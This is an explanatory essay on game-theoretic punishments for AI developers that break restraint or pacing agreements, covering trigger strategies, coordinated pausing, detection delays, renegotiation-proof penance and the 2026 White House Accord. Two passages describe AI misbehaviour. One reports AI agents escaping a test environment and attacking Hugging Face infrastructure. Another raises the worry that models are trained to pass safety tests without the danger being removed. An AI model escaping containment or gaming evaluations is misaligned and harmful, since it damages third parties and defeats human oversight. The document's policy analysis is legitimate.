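# Credible Punishments for AI Developers That Break Restraint Agreements

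## Restraint agreements among AI developers and what a punishment must do

A restraint agreement is a written or unwritten understanding in which competing AI developers limit how fast or how riskily they build and release their models. The most important parties are the frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable yet built, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They might agree to delay a training run, keep a dangerous model off the market or meet a common safety standard. Each of these takes time and reduces revenue. A company defects when it breaks the agreement to avoid these losses, carrying on as before while its competitors hold back. Punishment is a loss that other parties impose on a company because it defected.

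No court enforces most agreements of this kind, so they last only as long as each member expects cheating to leave it worse off. That requires a credible threat, which in game theory means one the punishers would still choose to carry out after a defection. Punishing usually hurts the punishers too, and a company that expects them to back down for that reason can ignore the threat. It may also count on renegotiation, in which the parties agree after a defection to drop the punishment and restore the agreement.

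### Two developers and a slowdown

Suppose two developers have agreed to slow down, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement. In this invented example, a year in which both hold back is worth 3 to each developer, counting both profit and the lower chance of a disaster. A year in which both race is worth 1 to each. If only one races, it takes the customers and the lead and gets 5, and the other gets 0.

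If its competitor holds back, racing earns a company 5 instead of 3. If the competitor races, racing still earns more, 1 instead of 0. Both companies therefore race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the industry in the summer of 2026.

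Repetition can sustain restraint because companies can punish this year's defection next year. If the punishment is that both race from then on, the defector gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Whether this deters it depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a payoff of 1 received a year later. With δ at 0.9, next year's loss of 2 is worth 1.8 today, the following year's is worth 1.62, and the whole series adds up to 18, far more than the gain. With δ at 0.3, the losses are worth 0.6, then 0.18, and add up to less than 1, so the company does better by defecting. A low δ can reflect impatient management, but it can also reflect a patient company's doubt that there will be a next round, for instance because it expects somebody to win the race outright before then.

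The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model, though. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that the model can make the situation look harder than it is. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. If your side builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%; if the other side does, 60%; if neither rushes, 10%. When the other side is rushing, you have reason to rush as well. When it is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back even if nobody would punish you for rushing. This kind of game is called a stag hunt. Each side wants to do whatever the other does, so restraint and racing are both stable.

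How far this helps depends on how much a company values winning. If extinction is worth 0 and a world shaped by the company's own victory is worth 1, then on Carlsmith's percentages, rushing against a restrained competitor is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared world that follows. Restraint is better only if that shared world is worth more than about 0.56. A developer that wants victory badly enough, or doesn't believe the 50% figure, again has a reason to cheat. Carlsmith grants much of this, noting that an actor who does not believe in the risk may rush whatever the others do, and may not want a general slowdown in the first place. Punishments matter most for the member of the agreement who fears catastrophe least, so a designer should keep that member's payoffs in mind.

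### What developers had agreed to by December 2026

The public statements of 2026 contain a good deal of support for restraint and very little that a company could be punished for breaking.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, counts 1,224 signers and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The statement does not commit any company to slowing down. According to Axios, its signers do concede that no laboratory can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", which is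 a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with employee-like access, the means to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and called on governments to require it of the others.
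2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due regard to how hard compliance is to verify.

Only the agreement among companies in democratic countries would be a restraint agreement between developers, and it was still a proposal when Amodei wrote the essay. Under pacing, as Amodei uses the term, companies would continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His outline of the steps includes no penalty for a company that joins and then cheats.

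The nearest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. First, a company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems found.

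None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI, so the Accord restrains risk at most, and even its wording on risk is weak. A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments criticizes that wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and the word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices. This reading is slightly too harsh, because the closing lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. But a company can hardly be caught breaking a commitment to "robust" controls when there is no measure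 of robustness.

The Accord names no penalty and no enforcer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told journalists that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Membership is also incomplete, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

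The Accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. They also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The deadlines make violations of the Accord easier to see, since outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. Neither account mentions a consequence for a company that has not hired one.

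### Coordinated pausing, the most developed design

A fuller design has existed since 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out a scheme in which one company's dangerous discovery stops the others too. It runs in five steps:

1. Developers or outside bodies test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
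2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and pauses the development and release of similar models and the publication of related research.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safety precautions in place, possibly with outside help.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may sit higher than the danger threshold that set off the pause.

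Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and the main difference between them is who stands behind it.

| Version | Who monitors | What a company faces if it does not pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; whistleblowers may come forward | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with an arbitrator for disputes | Contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all the developers hire | Damages for breaking the audit contract |
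| Required pausing | A government regulator | Administrative fines |

Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing last. Public attention can drift when pauses are rare, companies can try to turn opinion against the scheme, and a very profitable model may be worth some bad press. Contracts are firmer, but courts in many countries will not easily force a company to do what it promised. A developer can also refuse to pause and treat the penalty as a cost of doing business, so Alaga and Schuett propose large penalties tied to revenue. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could make a pausing commitment a condition of membership, and that cloud providers could write into their terms of service that a company loses access to computing power during a pause.

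They considered the mutual auditor the most promising version for the near term, with legal requirements to follow eventually. Fines from a regulator would, in their view, produce the highest compliance, but legislation is slow, companies may lobby for weak rules, and a government friendly to the industry may tell its regulator not to enforce them. They acknowledged that the benefits they claimed for the scheme rested mainly on "abstract plausibility considerations", and nobody had tried it. They also doubted that frontier developers would sign a legally binding pausing agreement at all, and three years later the White House Accord gives little reason to think they were wrong.

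Another weakness of the scheme is that a pause hurts some companies more than others. A developer that is behind might want to trigger one to catch up, and a developer that is ahead might trigger one dishonestly to hold its competitors back. A rule that punishes everyone who keeps working during a pause would then punish some companies for ignoring a false alarm.

### Seeing a defection

All of these sanctions depend on somebody noticing the breach. In the example of the two developers, a company gained 2 by cheating, so a penalty of 3 deters it if detection is certain. If the company expects to be caught only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 1.5, which is less than the gain from cheating. Late detection also weakens deterrence, because the defector keeps its gains for longer and discounts a penalty that comes later.

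A breach is obvious when a company releases a model it promised to withhold. But most of what a restraint agreement would cover happens out of public view, including training runs, fine-tuning, internal use of models and decisions to skip tests. Even a published evaluation is weaker evidence than it seems. Alaga and Schuett note that outside testers examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released, and they worry that developers will train models to pass the tests without removing the danger. Their suggestions include whistleblower programmes, outside investigators with a right to documents and interviews, and digital fingerprints that show whether the audited and released models are the same. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

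Developers can also make the mistake of punishing a company that kept the agreement. If they punish on rumour, an honest company can lose as much as a cheat, so honesty no longer gives it an advantage. Vague terms make this problem worse, because two companies can look at the same conduct and disagree in good faith about whether it was a defection.

### Four punishments and what each has to achieve

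Once the other developers see a defection, they can respond in four main ways. They can drop their own restraint and go back to racing. They can exclude the defector from shared safety work, such as joint research, incident warnings and membership of common bodies, as far as competition law allows. They can publicize the broken promise and leave customers, employees and investors to react. Or they can call on governments to regulate, which leaves the punishment to a body with legal powers. Going back to racing needs nobody's permission, but it brings back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. Exposure is easy for the companies that do it, but its effect is uncertain. New regulation may bind the companies that asked for it as tightly as it binds the defector.

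A punishment must hurt the defector by more than it gained from defecting, after allowing for any delay before it takes effect and the chance that the defection goes unnoticed. Exclusion from safety research, for example, is a light penalty for a company that cares little about safety, and such a company is also more likely to defect.

In the numerical example, companies would carry out the threat to race because doing so is in their own interest. A company whose competitor is racing gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it keeps holding back. But if a race between two companies were far more dangerous than one company racing alone, the injured company might prefer to keep holding back.

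A punishment must also survive an offer to forgive and start again. Suppose both companies have raced for a year with a payoff of 1 each, and the defector proposes going back to 3 each. Both gain by accepting. But a company that foresees this offer before it cheats expects only a short race, so it has less to lose by cheating. Game theorists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if, once it is due, at least one party has a reason to reject an offer to abandon it.

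## Theory: when the threat of a return to racing deters

Cartels, like AI developers that agree to restraint, need a way to punish cheats. Their members agree to keep prices high, but each can profit by undercutting the others, and no court will enforce the deal. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, described a strategy that can sustain such a deal. As Green and Porter (1984) summarize it in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, firms that suspect cheating return permanently to ordinary competition, and none gains by cheating if they do not discount future profits too steeply. The equivalent for AI developers is permanent reversion to racing, in which one defection ends everyone's restraint.

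### The deterrence condition

Game theorists write the four payoffs as letters: T for racing while the other side holds back, R for joint restraint, P for joint racing and S for holding back alone. In the two-developer example, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, and each period is a year.

A company that keeps the agreement gets R every year, and that stream is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A company that defects gets T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

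R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, the right-hand side is 2/4, so the threat deters any company whose δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, lasting restraint is worth 15 and defection is worth 9.

The threat is credible because S, which does not appear in the condition, is lower than P. A company that expects the others to go on racing whatever it does would therefore do worse by holding back. This makes joint racing an equilibrium, meaning that no company can do better by changing only its own conduct. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a teaching chapter on cartels, makes the same point. After the breakdown, the firms repeat what they would do in a single encounter, so none has a reason to deviate. The threat is credible only in a narrow sense, because the companies might still agree together to forgive the defection.

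*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, notes that firms can always return to ordinary competition, but that this may not hurt a cheat enough to deter it. One reason is that the group may have too many members. In the report's simplest case, n identical firms sell the same product, and the threshold for δ is 1 − 1/n. The threshold rises with n because each firm's share of the agreed profit shrinks, while a cheat still takes all the customers. It is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five, the number of AI developers that signed the White House Accord. AI models differ enough that a tiny price cut would not win the whole market, so 0.8 is not an estimate for the AI industry, but adding members should still raise the threshold.

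Outsiders also weaken the threat, because members have less to lose from a breakdown if a newcomer might compete their profits away anyway. If there is a 50% chance of this each period, the two-firm threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A developer that never joined the agreement could have the same effect.

The defector must also be unable to escape the punishment. Berker and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* that permanent retaliation fails in a large anonymous pool, where a defector can move on to a new partner who doesn't know its record. Frontier developers are few and well known, so this problem matters less for them.

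### How long the race has to last

At δ = 0.8, the companies in the example can deter defection without racing permanently. Suppose they race for a fixed number of years after a defection and then restore the agreement. The defector loses 2 in the first year of racing, worth 1.6 today, which is less than the 2 it gained. In the second year it loses another 1.28 in today's terms, so its total loss exceeds its gain. Two years of racing deter any company with δ above about 0.62, three years lower the threshold to 0.54, and permanent racing lowers it only to 0.5. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from the first few years, and the punishers lose much less if the punishment has an end date.

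These figures assume that cheating is equally tempting every year. At δ = 0.8, permanent racing lowers a defector's future payoffs by 8 in today's terms, so a company will defect in any year when racing alone would bring it more than 11. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the same weakness in cartels, which are hardest to sustain when demand peaks, because the gain from cheating is unusually large and the punishment will come when demand is closer to normal. The closest equivalent in AI is probably a company that has just trained an exceptional model and is supposed to keep it off the market.

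### Slow detection

So far the others have reacted a year after the defection. If it takes them L years, the defector collects T in each of those years before the race begins, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With δ = 0.8 and a right-hand side of 0.5, the threat still deters if secrecy lasts three years (0.8³ = 0.512), but not if it lasts four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same rule for cartels whose members can change their prices only at intervals, and add that even detailed information may be of little use to a cartel if it arrives late.

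In practice the defector doesn't know in advance when the others will find out. Suppose they have a fixed chance each year of discovering a continuing defection. At δ = 0.8, a 25% chance each year is just enough to deter it. Discovery would then take four years on average, but this deters defection even though a known delay of four years would not, because the defector might be discovered and lose its gains in the first year or two.

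*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about countries that might secretly advance their AI in breach of an agreement. They can be deterred without near-certain detection if the chance of catching a cheat within its breakout window, the time it needs to get decisively ahead, is high enough. According to the paper, faster detection deters better, but a country will not join if the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to it.

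### A race that somebody wins

A cartel can expect to be selling the same product next year, but AI developers may expect the competition to end when one of them builds a system so capable that the others never catch up. Suppose the chance of this is 40% each year. A payoff one year away then arrives only 60% of the time, so the effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. That is below 0.5, so even the threat of permanent racing fails to deter. The break-even chance is 37.5%. Slow detection weakens the threat further. If the yearly chance is only 10%, the effective factor is 0.72, and the threat still deters if violations stay secret for two years, but not if they stay secret for three.

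Market growth has the opposite effect because it makes future profits weigh more. Ivaldi and colleagues allow for this by multiplying δ by one plus the growth rate. If all the payoffs in the example grew by 5% a year, 0.48 would become 0.504 and the threat would just work again. If the end date were certain, however, the threat would fail. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives the standard argument that nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so everyone defects then. That leaves nothing to lose in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the start.

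The 40% calculation assumes that someone is as likely to win under restraint as in a race. If only racing can produce a winner, restraint preserves the future payoffs that a defector would lose. At δ = 0.8, lasting restraint is then again worth 15, and defection is worth about 5.9.

But the calculation also leaves out any prize for winning the race, which may be the whole reason a company that expects to win would race. For example, the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) set the final prize at 100, compared with 4 for a single round. A few years of lost profit would hardly offset a better chance at a prize of that size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore looks for the kind of agreement that least increases the first defector's probability of winning. Such an agreement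 lowers T, the gain from cheating, whereas a harsher punishment lowers the payoffs that come afterward.

### Punishments harsher than racing

In the example, nothing can hurt a company more than joint racing, since a company that races gets at least 1 whatever the others do. Real companies have more options, including some that are worse for everyone than joint racing. Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) showed that the most effective symmetric punishments, those that treat all the firms alike, have a form called stick and carrot. The firms first act in a way that leaves them all worse off than ordinary competition would, and then return to cooperation.

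Suppose the two developers can also start a price war by selling access to their models below cost. If both fight, each loses 2 that year. A company that doesn't fight gets 0. The rule is that any defection leads to one year of price war and then renewed restraint. If either company doesn't fight, the year of war starts again.

At an effective δ of 0.48, the threat of permanent racing failed to deter cheating, but the threat of one year of war, which is worse than racing, succeeds. A defector gains 2 now but gets −2 instead of 3 next year, and that loss of 5 is worth 2.4 today, more than the gain. When the year of war comes, a company that stays out saves 2, but it brings on another year of war in place of restraint. That loss is again worth 2.4, so the company fights.

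Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, generalized the idea. In his framework, a strategy consists of a path for the parties to follow and a punishment for any departure from that path or from an earlier punishment. The reward at the end of a punishment matters as much as the losses it imposes, because the prospect of restored cooperation makes the punishers willing to bear their own losses. In a passage quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), he describes this reward, the carrot, as the most attractive collusive regime that the firms can credibly offer.

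It is hard to find a suitable punishment for AI developers. A deliberately reckless race would certainly be worse than an ordinary one, but it would also endanger everybody outside the agreement. A price war over existing models would avoid that danger, but it would hurt a company with large profits from other businesses much less than one that depends on AI sales. When the time came to start the price war, both sides would also prefer not to. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that parties who can talk to each other would carry out such punishments.

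### Punishing the innocent

Green and Porter dropped the assumption that firms can see who cheated. In their model, each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. A low price can mean somebody overproduced or demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they compete normally for a fixed time before resuming the cartel.

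In the model's equilibrium, no firm cheats, but firms still punish each other with price wars. Weak demand triggers every price war, and every firm knows this. The firms fight anyway because if they ignored a low price, overproducing would become safe and the agreement would no longer be in anyone's interest. In Green and Porter's worked example, the weekly chance of a false alarm is 2.5% and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one a year. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

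False alarms are also a reason to make punishments temporary, though more frequent false alarms require longer punishments. In the earlier example of two developers with δ = 0.8, suppose that each year of joint restraint has a 10% chance of a false alarm and that real defections are always detected. Two years of racing after each alarm still deter cheating, and the agreement is worth 13.7 to each company, compared with 15 without false alarms. Permanent racing would also deter cheating, but the agreement would be worth only 12.1 because the first false alarm would end it. If the chance of a false alarm is 20%, deterrence takes three years of racing instead of two.

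Developers often could not easily tell whether a competitor had broken the agreement, since a sudden improvement in its model may instead come from a more efficient method its researchers found. Green and Porter's model requires firms to carry out the punishment even when they believe no one cheated, but it is hard to imagine a board approving a return to racing against a competitor it believes to be innocent, purely to keep the rule intact. Embedded evaluators would make the signal more accurate and make it easier to punish only the violator. The firms in Green and Porter's model cannot isolate a suspect and have to punish the whole industry, as a return to racing would.

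### How well the theory fits AI

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adapted the theory to AI after Amodei's call for pacing. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady pace g, which is slower than full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at the rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β. Pacing means that both firms advance at pace g.

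What happens depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead, which Fudenberg and Koh measure as a rate of disaster:

| Danger | What the firms do | Is the threat to race credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, because neither loses enough by it | Yes, but it deters nobody |
| Between the two limits | They may race or pace | Yes, and it can sustain pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can pace, but endless racing is no longer an equilibrium | No, but pacing holds without it |

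Friedman's logic still applies in the middle range of danger. Both firms pace, and if either stops, both race forever. No harsher punishment is available in this range, because joint racing already gives each firm its lowest payoff in any equilibrium. When the danger is high, a firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so a threat to race forever is not credible.

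In this model, the danger depends only on the more capable company, so once a defector is racing, the other company adds no risk by joining in. But two companies racing could well be more dangerous than one, for instance if each cuts its testing to keep up with the other. The model may therefore understate the harm a company does to itself by punishing a defector. Suppose the added danger lowers P in the example from 1 to −1. An injured company then does better to hold back and take 0 than to race, so its threat to race is not credible, and the defector keeps its 5 every year.

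Cartel theory also leaves out a lasting benefit of defecting from a restraint agreement. A developer that raced last year has a better model, whereas a firm that cut its prices last year has no particular advantage in this year's price war. If the developer's lead is worth an extra 1 in every year of the race that follows, the threshold for δ in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At δ = 0.8, the threat no longer deters if the lead is worth more than 1.5 a year. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same point about innovative industries, where a breakthrough reduces the harm that competitors can do to the firm that made it.

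Fudenberg and Koh include this effect when they let firms hide their internal models for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that defects in secret builds a lead that never closes, because its rival can do no better than go at full speed after finding out. In the middle range of danger, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough, and the maximum delay is shorter when the danger is lower. With the growth and discount rates from one of their illustrations, and a danger that stays constant once the firms are ahead of safety, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. By their formula, pacing can survive a delay about seven times as long at a danger of 0.9 as at 0.6. Companies that see only a moderate danger therefore have the greatest need to know what models their rivals are running internally.

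The model also assumes that both firms agree on how large the danger is, but real developers disagree. A company that thinks the danger is small expects to lose little when everyone races. If it puts P, its payoff when everyone races, at 2.5 instead of 1, the condition requires a δ of at least 0.8, which leaves no room for slow detection, a head start or an early winner. If it thinks racing is as good for it as joint restraint, no discount factor is high enough, because it loses nothing it values when the others return to racing.

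## Theory: whether renegotiation empties the threat

The threat of permanent racing depends on two companies continuing to race when both could gain by stopping. In the two-developer example, a company gets 5 a year from racing alone, 3 from joint restraint, 1 from joint racing and 0 from holding back alone, and the discount factor δ is 0.8. After a defection, permanent racing has a present value of 5 to each company, while a fresh start has a present value of 15. Both the defector and the company it cheated would therefore prefer to return to the agreement.

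A company that foresees this has no reason to keep the agreement. It gets 5 in the year it cheats, followed by a restored agreement worth 0.8 × 15 = 12 today. Cheating is therefore worth 17, while keeping the agreement is worth only 15. Ray (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, calls this a paradox because parties need to talk to agree on cooperation, but may lose that cooperation if they can still talk after a defection.

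### Defining a renegotiation-proof punishment

A complete agreement specifies what each company does after every possible sequence of events, including a defection in the middle of a punishment. Farrell and Maskin call such an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if no company can ever gain by departing from it on its own, and no situation that can arise under it is better for both companies than another. If one were, companies in the worse situation could agree to act as if they were in the better one.

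Permanent racing fails the second condition because it is worth only 5 to each company, while restraint, which is also part of the plan, is worth 15 to each. A shorter race fails too. Two years of racing followed by restraint are worth 11.4 to each company when the race begins, so both would still rather skip the race.

Farrell and Maskin point out that if companies ignored past defections because nobody can undo them, no threat would be possible, since punishing a company means treating it differently because of what it did. As a compromise, their definition lets past conduct determine which of two outcomes follows, as long as neither is better for both companies.

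Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same test and called it internal consistency. Both pairs of economists thought it too weak. A plan to race every year whatever happens passes the test, because it leads to only one situation, worth 5 to each company, and so contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stronger version, which also requires that no other plan that passes the original test offers both companies more. This excludes permanent racing when a better plan is available, but in some games no plan meets the stronger standard. One of their examples is a pair of very patient firms that sell identical products and compete on price.

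Under Bernheim and Ray's less strict rule, a plan survives if it can beat, directly or through a chain of comparisons, every plan that beats it. At least one plan always survives, but for some intermediate discount factors in the prisoner's dilemma, the only survivors are plans in which behaviour cycles. Farrell and Maskin doubt that this rule would stop real negotiators from switching to a better plan. Companies that see one may not care that somebody could object to it too.

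Ray's notes contain an example that raises a deeper objection. A plan switches between two outcomes, one worth 1 and 2 to the players and the other worth 2 and 1. Neither outcome is better for both players, so the plan passes. But Ray argues that players who believe in this plan can use the choice between the two outcomes to reward and punish each other, and can thereby sustain an outcome worth 8 to each today. If so, believing in the plan lets the players achieve something they both prefer to it.

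All these definitions also assume that the talks succeed. Farrell and Maskin's negotiators know everything relevant and easily find a deal that suits both. Two companies that have just fallen out over a broken promise may be much worse at this. If so, a punishment that hurts both sides is more credible than the theory implies.

### A year of penance

Farrell conjectured in 1983 that permanent racing is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that survives renegotiation. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme 1986, published in 1989) disproved this by showing that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate if the punisher always profits from carrying out the punishment.

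A punishment of this kind is a penance. In the two-developer example, the developer that cheated holds back for a year while the other races, and then both return to the agreement. If the developer that cheated races during that year, its year of penance starts again.

| What follows a defection | Worth to the defector once it is due | Worth to the injured company once it is due | Worth of defecting in the first place |
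|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent racing | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Immediate forgiveness | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| One year of penance, then restraint | 12 | 17 | 14.6 |

Defecting is now worth 14.6, slightly less than the 15 from keeping the agreement. When the penance is due, the defector gets 12 by accepting it. If it refuses, it earns only 1 that year, because the other company is racing anyway. It still faces the penance the next year, so refusing is worth 10.6 in total. The injured company gets 17 if it continues the punishment and 15 if it forgives, so it rejects the offer of a fresh start, and the defector knows in advance that it will.

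The margin of 0.4 is thin. A defector gains 2 in the year it cheats and loses 3 in the year of penance, so a one-year penance deters only companies with δ of at least 2/3, whereas permanent racing deters those with δ as low as 0.5. A longer penance can deter less patient companies, but only if they are willing to serve it. A two-year penance works down to a δ of about 0.58, below which the defector would rather race forever. If a lottery decides after each year whether the penance continues, the companies can set the odds so that it works down to 0.5. Consistent with this, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin's (1989) reply to van Damme, reports the general result that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives renegotiation at exactly the discount factors at which it would survive if renegotiation were impossible.

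For other games, their method is to find, for each possible offender, a pair of actions that gives the offender less than the agreement does, even if it chooses its best response, and gives the other party at least as much. In the example, a defector can get at most 1 against a racing competitor, which is less than the 3 it gets under the agreement, and the punisher gets 5. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof of the general theorem and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The numbers for the two developers do not depend on that proof.

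The recipe is harder to apply when firms compete on price. If two firms sell the same product, an offender can always undercut the punisher slightly and take its customers. Farrell and Maskin find that the punisher can prevent this by setting its prices at random, but the firms can then share the full cartel profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. For firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, a ninth is enough. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that very patient players in almost any two-player game have some weakly renegotiation-proof plan that wastes nothing, though it need not be the one they would have chosen. Safronov (2025), in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, contrasts cartels, whose members may forgive a cheat too soon if they can talk, with the prisoner's dilemma, where renegotiation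 "has no bite" because the players do not need a wasteful punishment.

A slowdown agreement resembles the prisoner's dilemma only if a developer that stops training falls behind. If it can keep most of its customers by cutting the price of its existing models, a year of penance may hurt it too little to deter cheating. At a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the penance has to lower its payoff by at least 2.5 to cancel the gain from cheating.

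### A pause by the defector alone

For AI developers, penance would mean that the defector stops training frontier models for a fixed period while its competitors go ahead without the agreed limits. The limits then apply to everyone again. Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing, by contrast, every developer stops.

Penance suits AI better than a return to racing in one respect, because it can take away the defector's head start. If the defector has to pause for about as long as it cheated, the others can catch up.

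But the penance deters cheating only if the defector actually pauses. If it secretly keeps training during its year of penance, it earns 1 that year instead of 0. Cheating is then worth 5 + 0.8 × 13 = 15.4, which is more than the 15 from restraint. Evaluators would therefore have to watch a paused company at least as closely as one that is keeping the agreement.

A defector might also refuse to pause because it fears its competitor would use the year alone at the frontier to win the race for good. Suppose a decisive win by the competitor would leave the defector with nothing, and neither company would win if both raced. The defector still prefers the penance unless it puts the chance of a decisive win above about 58%, because the alternative is permanent racing, which is worth so little.

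A bigger problem is that the punisher may worry about accidents with its own models. Going ahead alone for a year is worth 5 in the example, but a worried company may value it at much less. If it values that year at 2, punishing is worth 2 + 12 = 14 and forgiving is worth 15. Whenever it values the year below 3, both companies prefer forgiveness, so the defector can count on being forgiven.

Developers have had reason to worry about their own accidents. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents, running mostly on an internal OpenAI research model, escaped their isolated test environment in July 2026. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Soon after an incident like this, a company may not see a year of unrestrained development as a reward.

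If every developer felt that way, none would want to cheat, and the situation would be Carlsmith's stag hunt. Penance fails when an unafraid developer cheats and frightened developers have to punish it. That combination is quite likely, since the least worried developer is the most tempted to cheat.

The number of companies also matters. If one of five developers pauses, the other four would be racing each other, and each might earn closer to 1 than to 5. They would then prefer to forgive, even if none of them feared an accident.

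The punishers could instead stay within the agreed limits while the defector stops completely. They would keep their 3 a year and probably pick up some of the defector's customers, so they would have no reason to forgive. But in van Damme's scheme, the punisher's racing also gives the defector a reason to accept its penance. If the others hold back, a defector that refuses the penance earns 5 again, which raises the value of refusing from 10.6 to 14.6, while accepting is still worth only 12. The gentler scheme therefore requires evaluators who would notice within weeks that the defector had not stopped, and competitors who would then race, which cautious companies may also be unwilling to do.

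Farrell and Maskin were not convinced that their definitions suit groups of three or more, because some members can make a deal without the rest. Suppose two developers want to forgive a third because they rely on it for computing power, and two others want it to pause. The two-player theory doesn't determine which side would prevail.

### Forgiveness and the cost of talking

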